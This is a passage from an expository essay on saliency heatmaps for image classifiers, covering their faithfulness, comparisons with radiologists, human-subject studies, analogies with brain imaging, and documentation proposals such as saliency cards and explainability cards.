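Here n is the number of runs, δ is the size of the largest change to the pixel, ε is the smallest effect on the output that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and L is 1, each run has a 40% chance of revealing an effect, and five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a chance above 90%. Covering the whole watermark at once, as occlusion does, takes far fewer runs, but then the result depends on what replaces the watermark.

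### Plausible maps and sound decisions

A heatmap can highlight a sensible region even when the model made its decision for a bad reason. Kuturin and colleagues' detector of AI-generated photographs initially scored 0.9999 out of a perfect 1 on photographs of products it had never seen. It had mostly learned to tell two file formats apart, because the genuine photographs were WebP files and the AI-generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers saved the AI-generated photographs as WebP files too, the score dropped to 0.7254.

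Compression leaves traces all over an image, so a heatmap cannot isolate them as it could a watermark. A map for this detector might highlight a scratch on a product, which would look like a good reason for suspicion. Even a perfectly faithful map would only show where the traces affected the output most, and a viewer would notice the scratch there instead of the traces. The researchers found the problem by converting the files, not by looking at heatmaps.

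An odd-looking map, however, doesn't prove the decision was unsound. This has caused difficulties in medicine, where researchers have compared heatmaps with radiologists' judgement. In one comparison, they applied seven saliency methods to networks trained to detect findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide a reference, and three others outlined them independently to show how closely experts agree. Software turned each heatmap into an outline by applying a threshold.

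Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower on average than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76% lower for lung lesions. It did worse on small findings and on long or irregular ones. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident, though the correlation was weak.

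The results for pacemakers, tubes and other devices were the most puzzling. The network scored 0.969 at detecting devices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the hottest point of the map fell on a device in only about 36% of cases. Perhaps the network recognised these patients from something else in the X-ray, or perhaps it used the devices and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, and both may be true.

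The coarse grid probably causes part of the problem. Grad-CAM produced 14 by 14 scores for X-rays that were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each score covered a square of roughly 140 pixels, much wider than a thin tube. A heatmap that misses a lesion altogether is a reason to investigate the network further, but it doesn't prove that the network made the diagnosis for the wrong reason.

### One image and the general rule

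A heatmap explains one output for one image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs, with the ears brighter on one heatmap than on the other. A viewer can't tell from either map how important ears are to the way the network classifies cats in general. To find out, they would have to judge many maps by eye.

Their alternative, called TCAV, asks about a concept and a whole class. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network, which gives a direction that stands for "striped". The software then checks, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step in this direction raises the zebra score:

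TCAV score = zebra photographs for which the step raises the score / all zebra photographs

If the step raises the score for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Random pictures can also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. The method can support a claim about a class, which a single heatmap cannot, but it can only detect concepts the user thinks to test.

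Generalising from one network to others trained on the same data is even riskier. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different inputs. A ranking that is correct for one model may therefore be wrong for another. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so if a company retrains its network, the old heatmaps may no longer apply, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

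### What people learn from heatmaps

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture. In some training sets the word always matched the object, and in others it was often wrong. A network could learn to use the object, the word or both. Kim and colleagues estimated which mattered more by testing each network on photographs without words, where a network that relied on the words would do badly.

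They then showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 online workers. Each worker saw maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for all three classes, four images at a time, and rated how important the object and the word had been to the network. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

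In one case, the network relied more on the cab than on the word, but the workers thought the word mattered more. Whenever the maps from one method gave the right impression, the maps from the other did not. A person who had seen maps from only one method could not have known whether they were misleading.

The experiment was limited to two methods and two networks, and the workers had to infer a general rule from a few examples, which is a hard test of heatmaps. Kim and colleagues were also presenting TCAV as a better alternative. TCAV scores closely matched the estimated truth, but the workers rated only saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would understand TCAV scores better.

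People have done better at narrower tasks, such as identifying which class a Guided Grad-CAM map depicted, which Selvaraju and colleagues tested. But this is easier than deciding whether to trust the model.

A more practical test is whether explanations improve the decisions people make at work. An article on AIhub describes such a test with fraud analysts, who saw a model's prediction either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved their decisions. These explanations were not image heatmaps, which might help a radiologist or a content moderator more. Kuturin and colleagues say they don't know how useful their heatmaps are to moderators, because they didn't test them with any.

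Such tests with people seem to be rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned terms such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126, but the paper gives 128 throughout.

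The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, and their search terms didn't include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. A paper that used only that phrase in its abstract would have counted as untested. They also mention an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated their methods with users. They reply that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their claims. The figure for the papers they did read may be more reliable. After excluding 16 that were off topic, they found that 46% of the rest had not tested their explanations on people, although all used terms that suggested such a test.

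The tests were often weak. Some involved only two or three experts, and 13 papers didn't say how many people took part. Many just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. A confusing but attractive heatmap could easily pass a test like that. A more useful test would show people a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions and measure whether the heatmaps help them spot the incorrect ones.

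## Whether a reader needs to know how the image was made

Few people who see a heatmap in a report could name its target, baseline and colour scale. On the strictest view, they can't learn anything about the network from it. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Different processes can produce the same picture.
2. Different processes justify different conclusions.
3. The picture does not reveal which process produced it.

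If all three premises are true, the picture alone does not justify a conclusion about the network. Each premise needs testing, and so does the further inference that the reader must therefore know how the picture was made.

### A heatmap drawn from a written answer

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, produced heatmaps with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, without using anything computed inside it. They gave it 33 pictures of places such as streets, corridors and parks, and prompted it to predict where people would look during ten seconds of free viewing. It was told to return 20 to 25 points as text, each with a horizontal position, a vertical position and a weight, for example x = 0.52, y = 0.38 and w = 1.0.

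A script then drew a disc with a radius of 40 pixels at each point, brighter for higher weights, blurred the discs and scaled the result to run from 0 to 1. After the blur, a single disc is about 150 pixels wide at half its peak brightness, in an image 1,536 pixels wide. The size and softness of the hot spots therefore come from the script, not from GPT-4o.

The result looks much like a Grad-CAM map when laid over the photograph, but it depends only on what GPT-4o wrote, not on gradients and activations. Wang and Vallejo made their maps of human gaze in a similar way from the eye movements of ten students, with smaller discs and a narrower blur. Without captions, a reader might be unable to tell apart a gaze map, a map of written answers and an attribution map.

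The first premise is therefore true if "the same picture" means pictures that a reader can't tell apart. Pictures can also be identical, for example when per-image scaling gives the same colours to two sets of scores that differ by a factor of a hundred. The premise matters less when the reader can rule out the alternatives. A radiologist whose hospital uses a single program knows that none of its heatmaps came from a chatbot's written answer. Even then, the target being explained or the program's settings may differ from one picture to the next.

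### When the process matters

Suppose one of Wang and Vallejo's maps for GPT-4o has a hot spot over a car. Someone might use it to support any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| People tend to look at the car | Recorded eye movements |
| GPT-4o predicted that people would look at the car | The text that GPT-4o returned |
| The car affected GPT-4o's answer | A comparison of its answers with the car visible and covered |

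The map directly supports the claim about GPT-4o's prediction. It gives some support to the claim about people, because the predictions correlated moderately with recorded gaze (0.52 on average). The map does not measure how the car affected the answer.

Readers also need to know the exact instruction given to the model. Wang and Vallejo call the results "risk heatmaps", but they asked the model about gaze in general. They told it to give high weights to hazards, faces, vehicles, animals and readable text, and to favour the centre slightly in some scenes. They consider the match with human gaze broadly consistent with negativity bias, people's tendency to pay more attention to threats. But a hazard could be bright because they told the model to give hazards high weights. The requested preference for the centre could also explain some of the match, since they compared the maps with chance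 and not with a plain blob in the middle. Readers can work this out only because the paper prints the instruction in full.

A reader does not always need to know how an image was made. A designer who wants to know where people will look in a street can judge a saliency map by how well it predicts recorded gaze, whether the prediction came from text or from activations. But when an image is used to support a claim about how a network reached its output, the reader needs some reason to think that the image measures that process.

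### What the picture itself can reveal

In principle, viewers can't tell from a photograph alone how it was made either. Roskies (2007), in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, compares a photograph of a suspect committing a crime with a painting that looks identical. A court would give the photograph more weight. People can still interpret photographs because they usually know that they are looking at one and understand roughly how a camera works.

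Roskies calls an image belief-transparent if it contains the information needed to interpret it, and belief-opaque if it does not. She considers most photographs transparent. A heatmap without a caption is largely opaque, though details such as an even tint across the background or a flat patch of the top colour can hint at how the maker scaled the scores.

Sundararajan and Taly make the best case for putting more of this information into the picture. They blamed poor rendering for much of the apparent failure of integrated gradients in the randomisation dispute, and recommended showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. With the scores drawn this way, the trained network's map highlighted whole strokes of a handwritten digit, while the maps from random networks looked disjointed. They argue that people look at the picture, not the numbers, so careless rendering can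 lose information in the scores.

Sundararajan and Taly scaled each of their maps separately, so they had to print the sum of the scores underneath to indicate how large the scores were. A shared colour scale could also have shown this. But the baseline being black and the class the map explained have to be stated in words, because no reader could learn them from any choice of colours. Sundararajan and Taly also say that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the results they were answering do not show the methods to be untrustworthy.

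The third premise is therefore true of an image shown on its own. The image's maker can weaken the premise considerably by adding a good scale and caption, but the reader then has to trust the caption.

### Interpretation before anyone looks

Careful rendering may not solve the problem. Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that the processing that makes a picture readable is already a form of interpretation, and he identifies two kinds.

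The first is dimensionality reduction. A layer of a network may represent an image with thousands of numbers, and a flat picture cannot accurately show all the distances between images represented this way. Even four points that are all equally far apart, like the corners of a triangular pyramid, cannot be drawn on a page without putting some pairs closer together than others. The drawing then shows a pattern that the points do not have.

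The second step is the regularisation of feature visualisations. Offert calls both steps "pre-interpretation" because they translate the network's internal states into human terms before the reader sees anything. In his view, those states are "non-concepts", which have no equivalent in ordinary experience, so people can describe them only in terms of things they are not.

Offert's example is open_nsfw, a classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornography and other images that are not safe to view at work. Gabriel Goh used activation maximisation with a learned prior to make images that the network scored from most to least pornographic. Pornography has no obvious opposite, but the least pornographic images looked pastoral, with hills and streams. Goh concluded that the training data had probably included such scenes as examples of safe images. Offert sees this as a human bias, because somebody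 had chosen a particular kind of picture to represent the absence of pornography. Yahoo released the network without its training data, so users could not check what kind of picture had been chosen.

The example supports Offert's point about hidden choices, but it also shows how hard such images are to interpret. Goh's generator, like any learned prior, may have supplied some of the scenery. Without the training data, nobody can tell how much of it came from the generator rather than the classifier.

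Offert recommends showing many images of an internal state instead of one, though he says there is no general solution. A hundred images from the same generator would still share its biases.

His argument is weaker for gradient maps, which have one position for every pixel and so need no reduction to two dimensions. A picture can also involve interpretation and still be reliable. A street map leaves out most of a city, yet people find their way with it because they know what its symbols stand for.

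### Lessons from brain images

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with the coloured brain images from functional MRI. Roskies assumes that most people see these images as photographs of brain activity. She offers only informal evidence for this, but explains in detail why it would be a mistake.

The scanner measures how a magnetic signal from water in the brain fades, which depends partly on the oxygen in the blood. Blood flow changes when nerve cells become more active, but the signal lags three to five seconds behind. The colours therefore represent an invisible signal several steps removed from the firing of nerve cells.

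Most of the images also show a difference between two tasks. Suppose a brain region has a signal of 10 while someone reads a sentence. The image shows a difference of 1 if the comparison task is reading single words, with a signal of 9, and 6 if it is looking at a blank screen, with a signal of 4. A different task with a signal of 8 would also show 6 if its comparison task had a signal of 2. The image therefore depends on the comparison task, which has a similar role to the baseline in integrated gradients, but a reader can't tell from the image which comparison task was used.

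The signal in a brain scan also doesn't distinguish activity that excites other nerve cells from activity that inhibits them. Both use energy and raise the signal, much as a heatmap of absolute values gives the same colour to evidence for and against a class. Researchers may also adjust several people's scans to a common brain shape and average them. The result looks just like an image of one person's brain.

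Experts can't see the comparison task in a brain image any more than other people can, but they know it exists, look it up, and consider whether it differs from the main task in some unintended way. Even specialists don't know exactly what the signal reveals about nerve cells.

People who know how an image was made can still disagree about what it shows, as specialists in brain imaging do. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025) announces a talk in which Roskies revisited two common ways of using brain images. Forward inference assigns a function to a brain region because the region is active during a task. Reverse inference infers a mental process from activity in a region. Specialists have long worried about reverse inference, but Roskies argues that they have been too hard on it and that forward inference is more problematic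 than they thought.

Roskies still considers brain images, within their limits, a reliable guide to where activity increases. Studies of people and animals have found that blood flow and brain activity rise together in many regions.

Heatmaps lack this kind of support, because researchers have no independent measurement of how much each pixel mattered to a network. But unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they can read every weight in the network and rerun it as often as they like with part of the image covered. When something about a heatmap is unknown, its maker could therefore often have found it out.

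### Relying on a tested instrument

Few doctors fully understand the physics of an MRI scanner, and most patients know even less, but both rely on the scans. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* makes this point and adds that doctors use paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. Perhaps people can rely on heatmaps in the same way. The three premises would still be true, but readers could leave understanding the process to the specialists who had tested it.

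*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) develops a general version of this idea, called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. The grounds for considering it reliable come from outside its internal workings and include its technical performance, sound scientific practice in building and using it, and scrutiny by a research community. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) earlier proposed similar reasons to trust computer simulations, such as robustness tests and a history of successes and failures.

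Durán gives the example of a microscope. People trust it because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

High accuracy alone does not show what a network has learned to detect. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%. This check suggests that the two groups of photographs differed consistently, but it cannot show that the difference had anything to do with crime.

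Durán argues that looking inside this network would not justify its outputs either, because the functions that produced an output cannot also be the evidence for believing it. Even if a perfectly faithful heatmap highlighted the mouth, nobody would be justified in calling the person a criminal. In a footnote, however, he allows that a defender of explanations could use an explanation to argue that a network had ignored the features that matter scientifically. So even if a heatmap could never justify accepting a conclusion, it may give a good reason to reject one.

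Blackman and Veerapen's *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They argue that doctors can assess an unexplained tool by looking at how its developers built and tested it, and by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. They point out that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

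A hospital may have excellent evidence that a network detects pneumonia, but that does not show that the heatmap correctly marks which parts of the X-ray led to the diagnosis. The heatmap has to be tested separately, and the results so far are discouraging. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concludes from the comparison of seven methods with radiologists that heatmaps may not be ready for use yet. In the tests with planted watermarks, no method consistently put nearly all of its score in the right place.

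Doctors can check some instruments against a second source. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study covering 24 countries, an intensive care doctor describes anaesthesia monitors that use patented algorithms and show only a number. A skilled doctor can look at the EEG, the raw recording of the brain's electrical activity, and form an independent opinion. A radiologist can similarly check a network's diagnosis against the X-ray, but can't confirm the heatmap this way, because the X-ray doesn't show what the network used.

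Test results also justify relying on an instrument only under conditions like those of the test. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred images. Many images from real clinics were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system often could not read them. The same applies to heatmap methods, as Kuturin and colleagues found when they switched to a better detector.

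People need some knowledge to read even a well-tested instrument. They can use a thermometer without knowing how it works, but they need to know the unit, because 40 degrees is a high fever in Celsius and a cold day in Fahrenheit. To read a heatmap, they need to know what the colours stand for and which output the map explains.

### The case for doing without the maps

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should base important decisions on models they can understand directly, rather than on opaque models with explanations attached.

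In one of Cynthia Rudin's examples, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both show which parts of the image were relevant to the network, but not how it used them. A caption could correctly state the method, target and colour scale of both maps without explaining why the network classified the photograph as a husky rather than a flute.

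Rudin also criticises showing a map only for the correct class, because readers then can't notice that other classes would produce the same map. Printing the dog and flute maps side by side would solve this part of the problem by showing readers that neither map explains the choice between the two classes, but it would not supply the missing explanation.

Another of her arguments is less convincing for heatmaps. She says that explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and would make the model unnecessary. This applies to explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME's weighted sum. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. A gradient map instead measures how sensitive the output is to each input. For the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, the scores (3, −2) are exactly these sensitivities. In a real network,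 the gradient is also exact, but it describes only the effect of small changes around one input, so it leaves out most of what the network does.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM and related methods can wrongly highlight parts of an image that the network's later layers do not use. This can happen in Grad-CAM because it averages the gradients across a channel's cells and multiplies every activation in the channel by that average. Suppose a channel has two cells with activations of 1 and 3, and the later layers use only the first. If the gradients are 4 and 0, their average is 2 and the map is (2, 6), so the unused cell has three times the value of the used one.

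Critics in medicine worry that such maps make people think they understand a network when they don't. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that the risk is greatest when a map matches a doctor's intuition, because the doctor then has no obvious reason to question it. A fuller caption might increase the risk if readers take the extra detail as a sign of accuracy.

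Rudin's alternative works best with tables of meaningful facts. She reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. A judge can apply the three rules by hand and see what they leave out. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that plausible explanations of an opaque model can discourage people from looking for an understandable one that is just as accurate.

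Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images and that deep networks perform far better on them than other methods. She thinks developers can still build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. Doing so may not remove the need for heatmaps, however. Norrenbrock and colleagues' bird classifier uses only a handful of features, but it still relies on heatmaps to show where it found them, so the questions about scaling and colour still apply.

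If no understandable model is as accurate as the network, a hospital has a harder choice. London, whom Blackman and Veerapen describe as a figurehead of the opposing camp, argues that preferring less accurate models puts patients at risk. Someone who agrees with him about using the network and with Rudin about its heatmaps could give doctors the network's diagnosis without the heatmap.

### Personal knowledge and independent checks

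A map can mislead readers even when the record of how it was made is complete. The Grad-CAM map that highlights an ignored cell would do so even if its caption listed every setting. People can also alter a network so that its maps mislead while its outputs stay practically the same, and an accurate record of the map would not reveal this. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that even harmless noise in a heart recording can move the highlighted region a long way without changing the prediction.

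The record of how a map was made is still valuable because it lets someone test the map, for instance by remaking it with another baseline or by trying the same method on a network that must rely on a known feature. A doctor with a patient waiting doesn't have time for such tests, and most other readers don't have access to the network. It is therefore unreasonable to expect every reader to know everything that affects a map, and some of this knowledge can be left to people who have the time and access to use it.

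*What do medical students actually need to know about artificial intelligence?* suggests a sensible minimum for doctors, again using MRI as its example. They need to know when a scan is appropriate, how to interpret it, what can go wrong and how to explain the result to others, but not the physics that distinguishes two types of scan. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* applies a similar standard to saliency maps. A practitioner should be able to read one together with a radiology report and recognise a limitation of the method.

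Readers often need to know the consequences of a setting more than the setting itself. A radiologist who has never heard of integrated gradients will learn little from "integrated gradients with a black baseline", but from "this map cannot highlight black areas, even if the network relied on them" she can tell that the map could miss a dark fracture. Whoever writes that warning has to understand the method, and someone else has to be able to check the warning.

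How much each person needs to know depends on the question, as in these examples:

| Question | What the reader must know | What someone accountable must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Where should I look again on this X-ray? | Which finding the map is for, what the colours mean and which findings it tends to miss | How often the hot region contained the finding in similar patients |
| Did my network rely on the watermark? | Whether a hot region can count against the class, and whether the map can miss a clue | Whether the method finds a planted watermark, and whether covering the real one changes the output |
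| Was it right to reject my refund claim? | What the network's output was, who made the decision and how to challenge it | Whether the network detects edited photographs reliably, and whether the map comes from the photograph in dispute |

Developers can often both read the map and run the tests. A customer whose claim was rejected usually can't do either, so a heatmap is of little use to them unless someone else can examine the case.

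Theunissen and Browning argue that heatmaps and accuracy scores can't by themselves give doctors a reason to rely on a system, because doctors also need grounds for trusting the people who designed it. They draw a comparison with surgical consent forms, which reassure patients only because patients already trust the training, licensing and oversight of surgeons. They conclude that doctors need an "institutional explanation" that covers the decisions behind the design, the steps taken to make the system work in real clinics, and the arrangements for auditing it over time.

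An institutional explanation could also be an empty assurance if only the company can verify it. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, regulators increasingly demand proof that explanations are reproducible and trials showing that they make doctors' diagnoses more accurate. When a decision is disputed, at least one person who does not work for the company needs access to the network, the original image and every step between them.

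## Documenting a method

Much of what a reader needs to know about a heatmap applies to every heatmap made with the same method. Grad-CAM scores a coarse grid, for example, and integrated gradients needs a baseline. If these facts are written down once, readers don't have to collect them from research papers. Boggust and colleagues proposed saliency cards for this purpose, which are structured documents that each describe how one saliency method works, what it requires and how it performed in tests.

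### What a saliency card contains

To decide what to include, Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of them. They turned recurring properties into a list of attributes, used the list to compare methods, and repeated the process. This produced ten attributes in three groups.

| Group | Attribute | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether the method gives the same map every time for the same image, target and model | The gradient does, but RISE does not |
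| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | How much the map depends on settings the user chooses | The gradient has no settings, but integrated gradients needs a baseline |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | How little access to the model the method needs | A biologist who can only upload data to a company's website can't use Grad-CAM |
| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How much computing a map takes | For one photograph, the gradient takes about 0.01 seconds and LIME about 10 |
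| Methodology | Semantic directness | How easily people can understand what the scores mean | The gradient is the effect of a small change, while LIME's scores are the weights of a second model that imitates the first |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the scores reflect which changes to the input affect the output | If changing an applicant's age changes the decision, age should not score zero |
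| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the target | A biologist compares which parts of an antibody help it bind to different molecules |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model changes in a way that matters | A researcher compares maps from different stages of training |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Whether the map leaves out unnecessary features | XRAI scores whole regions, so its maps are less speckled than gradient maps |
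| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Whether what people see in the picture matches the scores | The brightness of a pixel should correspond to its score |

One researcher whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed computes maps for entire datasets and works only with convolutional networks. The researcher needs a fast method that gives the same map every time, but it doesn't have to work on other types of network. Grad-CAM takes about 0.01 seconds per photograph, so 100,000 photographs would take roughly 17 minutes. LIME would take more than eleven days, and its maps vary from run to run.

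A method's running time is more useful than a label such as "computationally efficient", because what counts as efficient depends on the task. Boggust and colleagues compared 11 methods and concluded that none is both model agnostic and computationally efficient. But by their own timings, RISE, which needs no access to the model's internals, takes about 0.1 seconds, the same as integrated gradients.

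For the sensitivity and perceptibility attributes, a card lists the results of published tests, such as those with random weights. Of the 33 evaluations, 15 concern input sensitivity and only two concern label sensitivity. Comparing the cards also shows that researchers have tested integrated gradients for input sensitivity much more thoroughly than Grad-CAM, which a user who reads only the original papers could easily miss.

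Boggust and colleagues also sorted the results into "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive", though they admit that this sorting is sometimes subjective. If an evaluation shows only that one method did better than another, it may be unclear whether either passed. They therefore say that cards must include a written summary of each result. The summary should also name the measure used, as with Grad-CAM's result in the random-weights test.

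### The interviews

Boggust and colleagues discussed the attributes with nine people in video calls of 30 to 60 minutes. They were three machine learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Everyone except the radiologist had used saliency methods, and all eight users had chosen their methods because they were popular in earlier work. Two also mentioned ease of implementation. The users were often unsure whether their method suited the task, but found it tedious to work this out from the papers.

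Their priorities conflicted. The biologist wanted a map to highlight few features, because colleagues might otherwise have to check the interactions between hundreds of amino acids. One of the developers wanted to see every feature that affected the output, since a sparse map might hide the model's reliance on something irrelevant. The radiologist was used to noise in medical images and did not need a sparse map either, but worried that a software vendor might choose important settings badly, as in the example of the black fracture.

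Boggust and colleagues report that participants used the cards to pick a well-suited method within a few minutes, and that the list of attributes made them more precise. One developer at first expected every method to be "faithful", but ended up asking for label and model sensitivity but not input sensitivity. A developer who advertises a method as faithful without specifying which of these sensitivities it has could mislead users who need the map to change when they alter their images.

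These are good reasons to think the cards help people discuss methods, but much weaker evidence that the cards help people choose well. Four of the nine participants came from the researchers' own professional network, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the chosen methods gave better answers. A stronger test would give some people cards and others the original papers, then measure how often each group chose a method that could find a planted watermark.

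Boggust told MIT News in 2023 that the cards were for everyone from researchers to lay users. Only one participant, a radiologist, was new to saliency methods, and the radiologist's interview covered just five of the ten attributes, each illustrated with X-rays. The paper does not mention showing the radiologist a complete card.

Choosing a better method may not lead to better decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, found many studies in which the method used to produce the maps made no difference to how well people performed, and others in which it did. In one experiment, people judged ages from photographs of faces just as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. A card may be more useful to a developer investigating a model than to someone who glances at a heatmap while making a decision.

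### Whether some tests should be compulsory

Every saliency map leaves out most of what the model does, and Boggust and colleagues argue that the map's purpose should determine what it leaves out. For example, someone who studies a single, unchanging model might accept less model sensitivity in return for more input sensitivity. They therefore object to the idea that a good method should pass every evaluation, which researchers imply when they call their evaluations "tests", "sanity checks" or "axioms".

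The interviews partly support this. For eight of the ten attributes, at least one participant called it essential and another called it unimportant. The exceptions were label sensitivity and hyperparameter dependence, which nobody called unimportant. Of the eight people who rated model sensitivity, six called it essential and only the biologist called it unimportant.

However, users may need a map that depends on the model even if they don't ask for one. The biologist's colleagues want to confirm that a model has learned biologically meaningful features. They may never compare two models, but they cannot find out what this model has learned from a map that would look the same with random weights. Some dependence on the model is therefore a minimum requirement for their purpose. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which pixels to cover to change the output.

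The biologist had a better objection, that nobody can be sure a change to a model is meaningful. Randomising a redundant layer, for instance, may hardly affect the output, so a good map should hardly change either. Binder and colleagues made a similar point about networks with skip connections. The test is still necessary, but this is a reason to design it carefully, for example by randomising the whole network.

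In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose an "explainability card" for medical AI. Doctors test whether a method is useful only after it has passed checks of consistency (similar images get similar maps), plausibility (the map agrees with what experts have marked) and fidelity (the map reflects how the model works). This saves doctors from spending time on poor explanations.

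They tried the first three checks on two methods related to Grad-CAM, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, using 150 artificial mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Because the images were artificial, they knew exactly where each lesion was. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image altered the maps noticeably, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM located the lesions much better than Eigen CAM.

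Plausibility is a questionable requirement, though. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map would highlight the background and score badly for plausibility, so the procedure could reject the map that exposes the flaw. However, they recommend assessing plausibility and fidelity separately and leave the pass marks to be set for each application, so their position is closer to that of Boggust and colleagues than it first appears.

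A more basic requirement comes from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They argue that an explanation must at least be informative, meaning that it gives some information about how the model behaves. A SHAP score alone may not meet this condition if the model is complex, because a very similar input could have a completely different score. They show that SHAP scores become informative if they come with a region in which they are stable enough:

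|score of feature j for x − score of feature j for x₀| ≤ εⱼ, for every input x in the region around x₀

Because SHAP is complete, stable scores also limit how far the output can vary. If a model has three features and each score stays within 0.1 of its value for x₀, the output can't change by more than 0.3 anywhere in the region. An uninformative explanation is probably not enough for any task. But whether an explanation is informative depends on the particular explanation and model, so no one can certify this once for the whole method.

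### Fact sheets, model cards and later proposals

Saliency cards follow the example of model cards and datasheets. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, report what a model does, who it is for and how well it works. Datasheets describe where a dataset came from and what it is for. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reports that many researchers have adopted both. A model card documents the network and a saliency card documents the method that explains it, so neither can replace the other.

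Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, had already proposed documenting explanation methods of every kind, not just saliency maps. Their fact sheets describe what a method can explain, how people interact with it, how usable and safe it is, and how its developers validated it. The safety part includes the risk that an explanation leaks information about the training data, a risk that saliency cards don't list among their attributes.

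Sokol and Flach also recommend recording whether each entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation, because an implementation can lose some of the algorithm's properties. For example, a description of the algorithm alone would not have revealed the software fault that caused Kuturin and colleagues' 100 blank maps.

The tests listed on a card need documentation too. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a card for each test, listing its assumptions, known failures and the ways a method could score well without being better. Their completed example covers the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. They warn that a method could do well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The example also shows that a card can easily confuse readers, because it treats a high score as good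 when a better map normally gives a smaller area, as the output falls faster. The template has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better.

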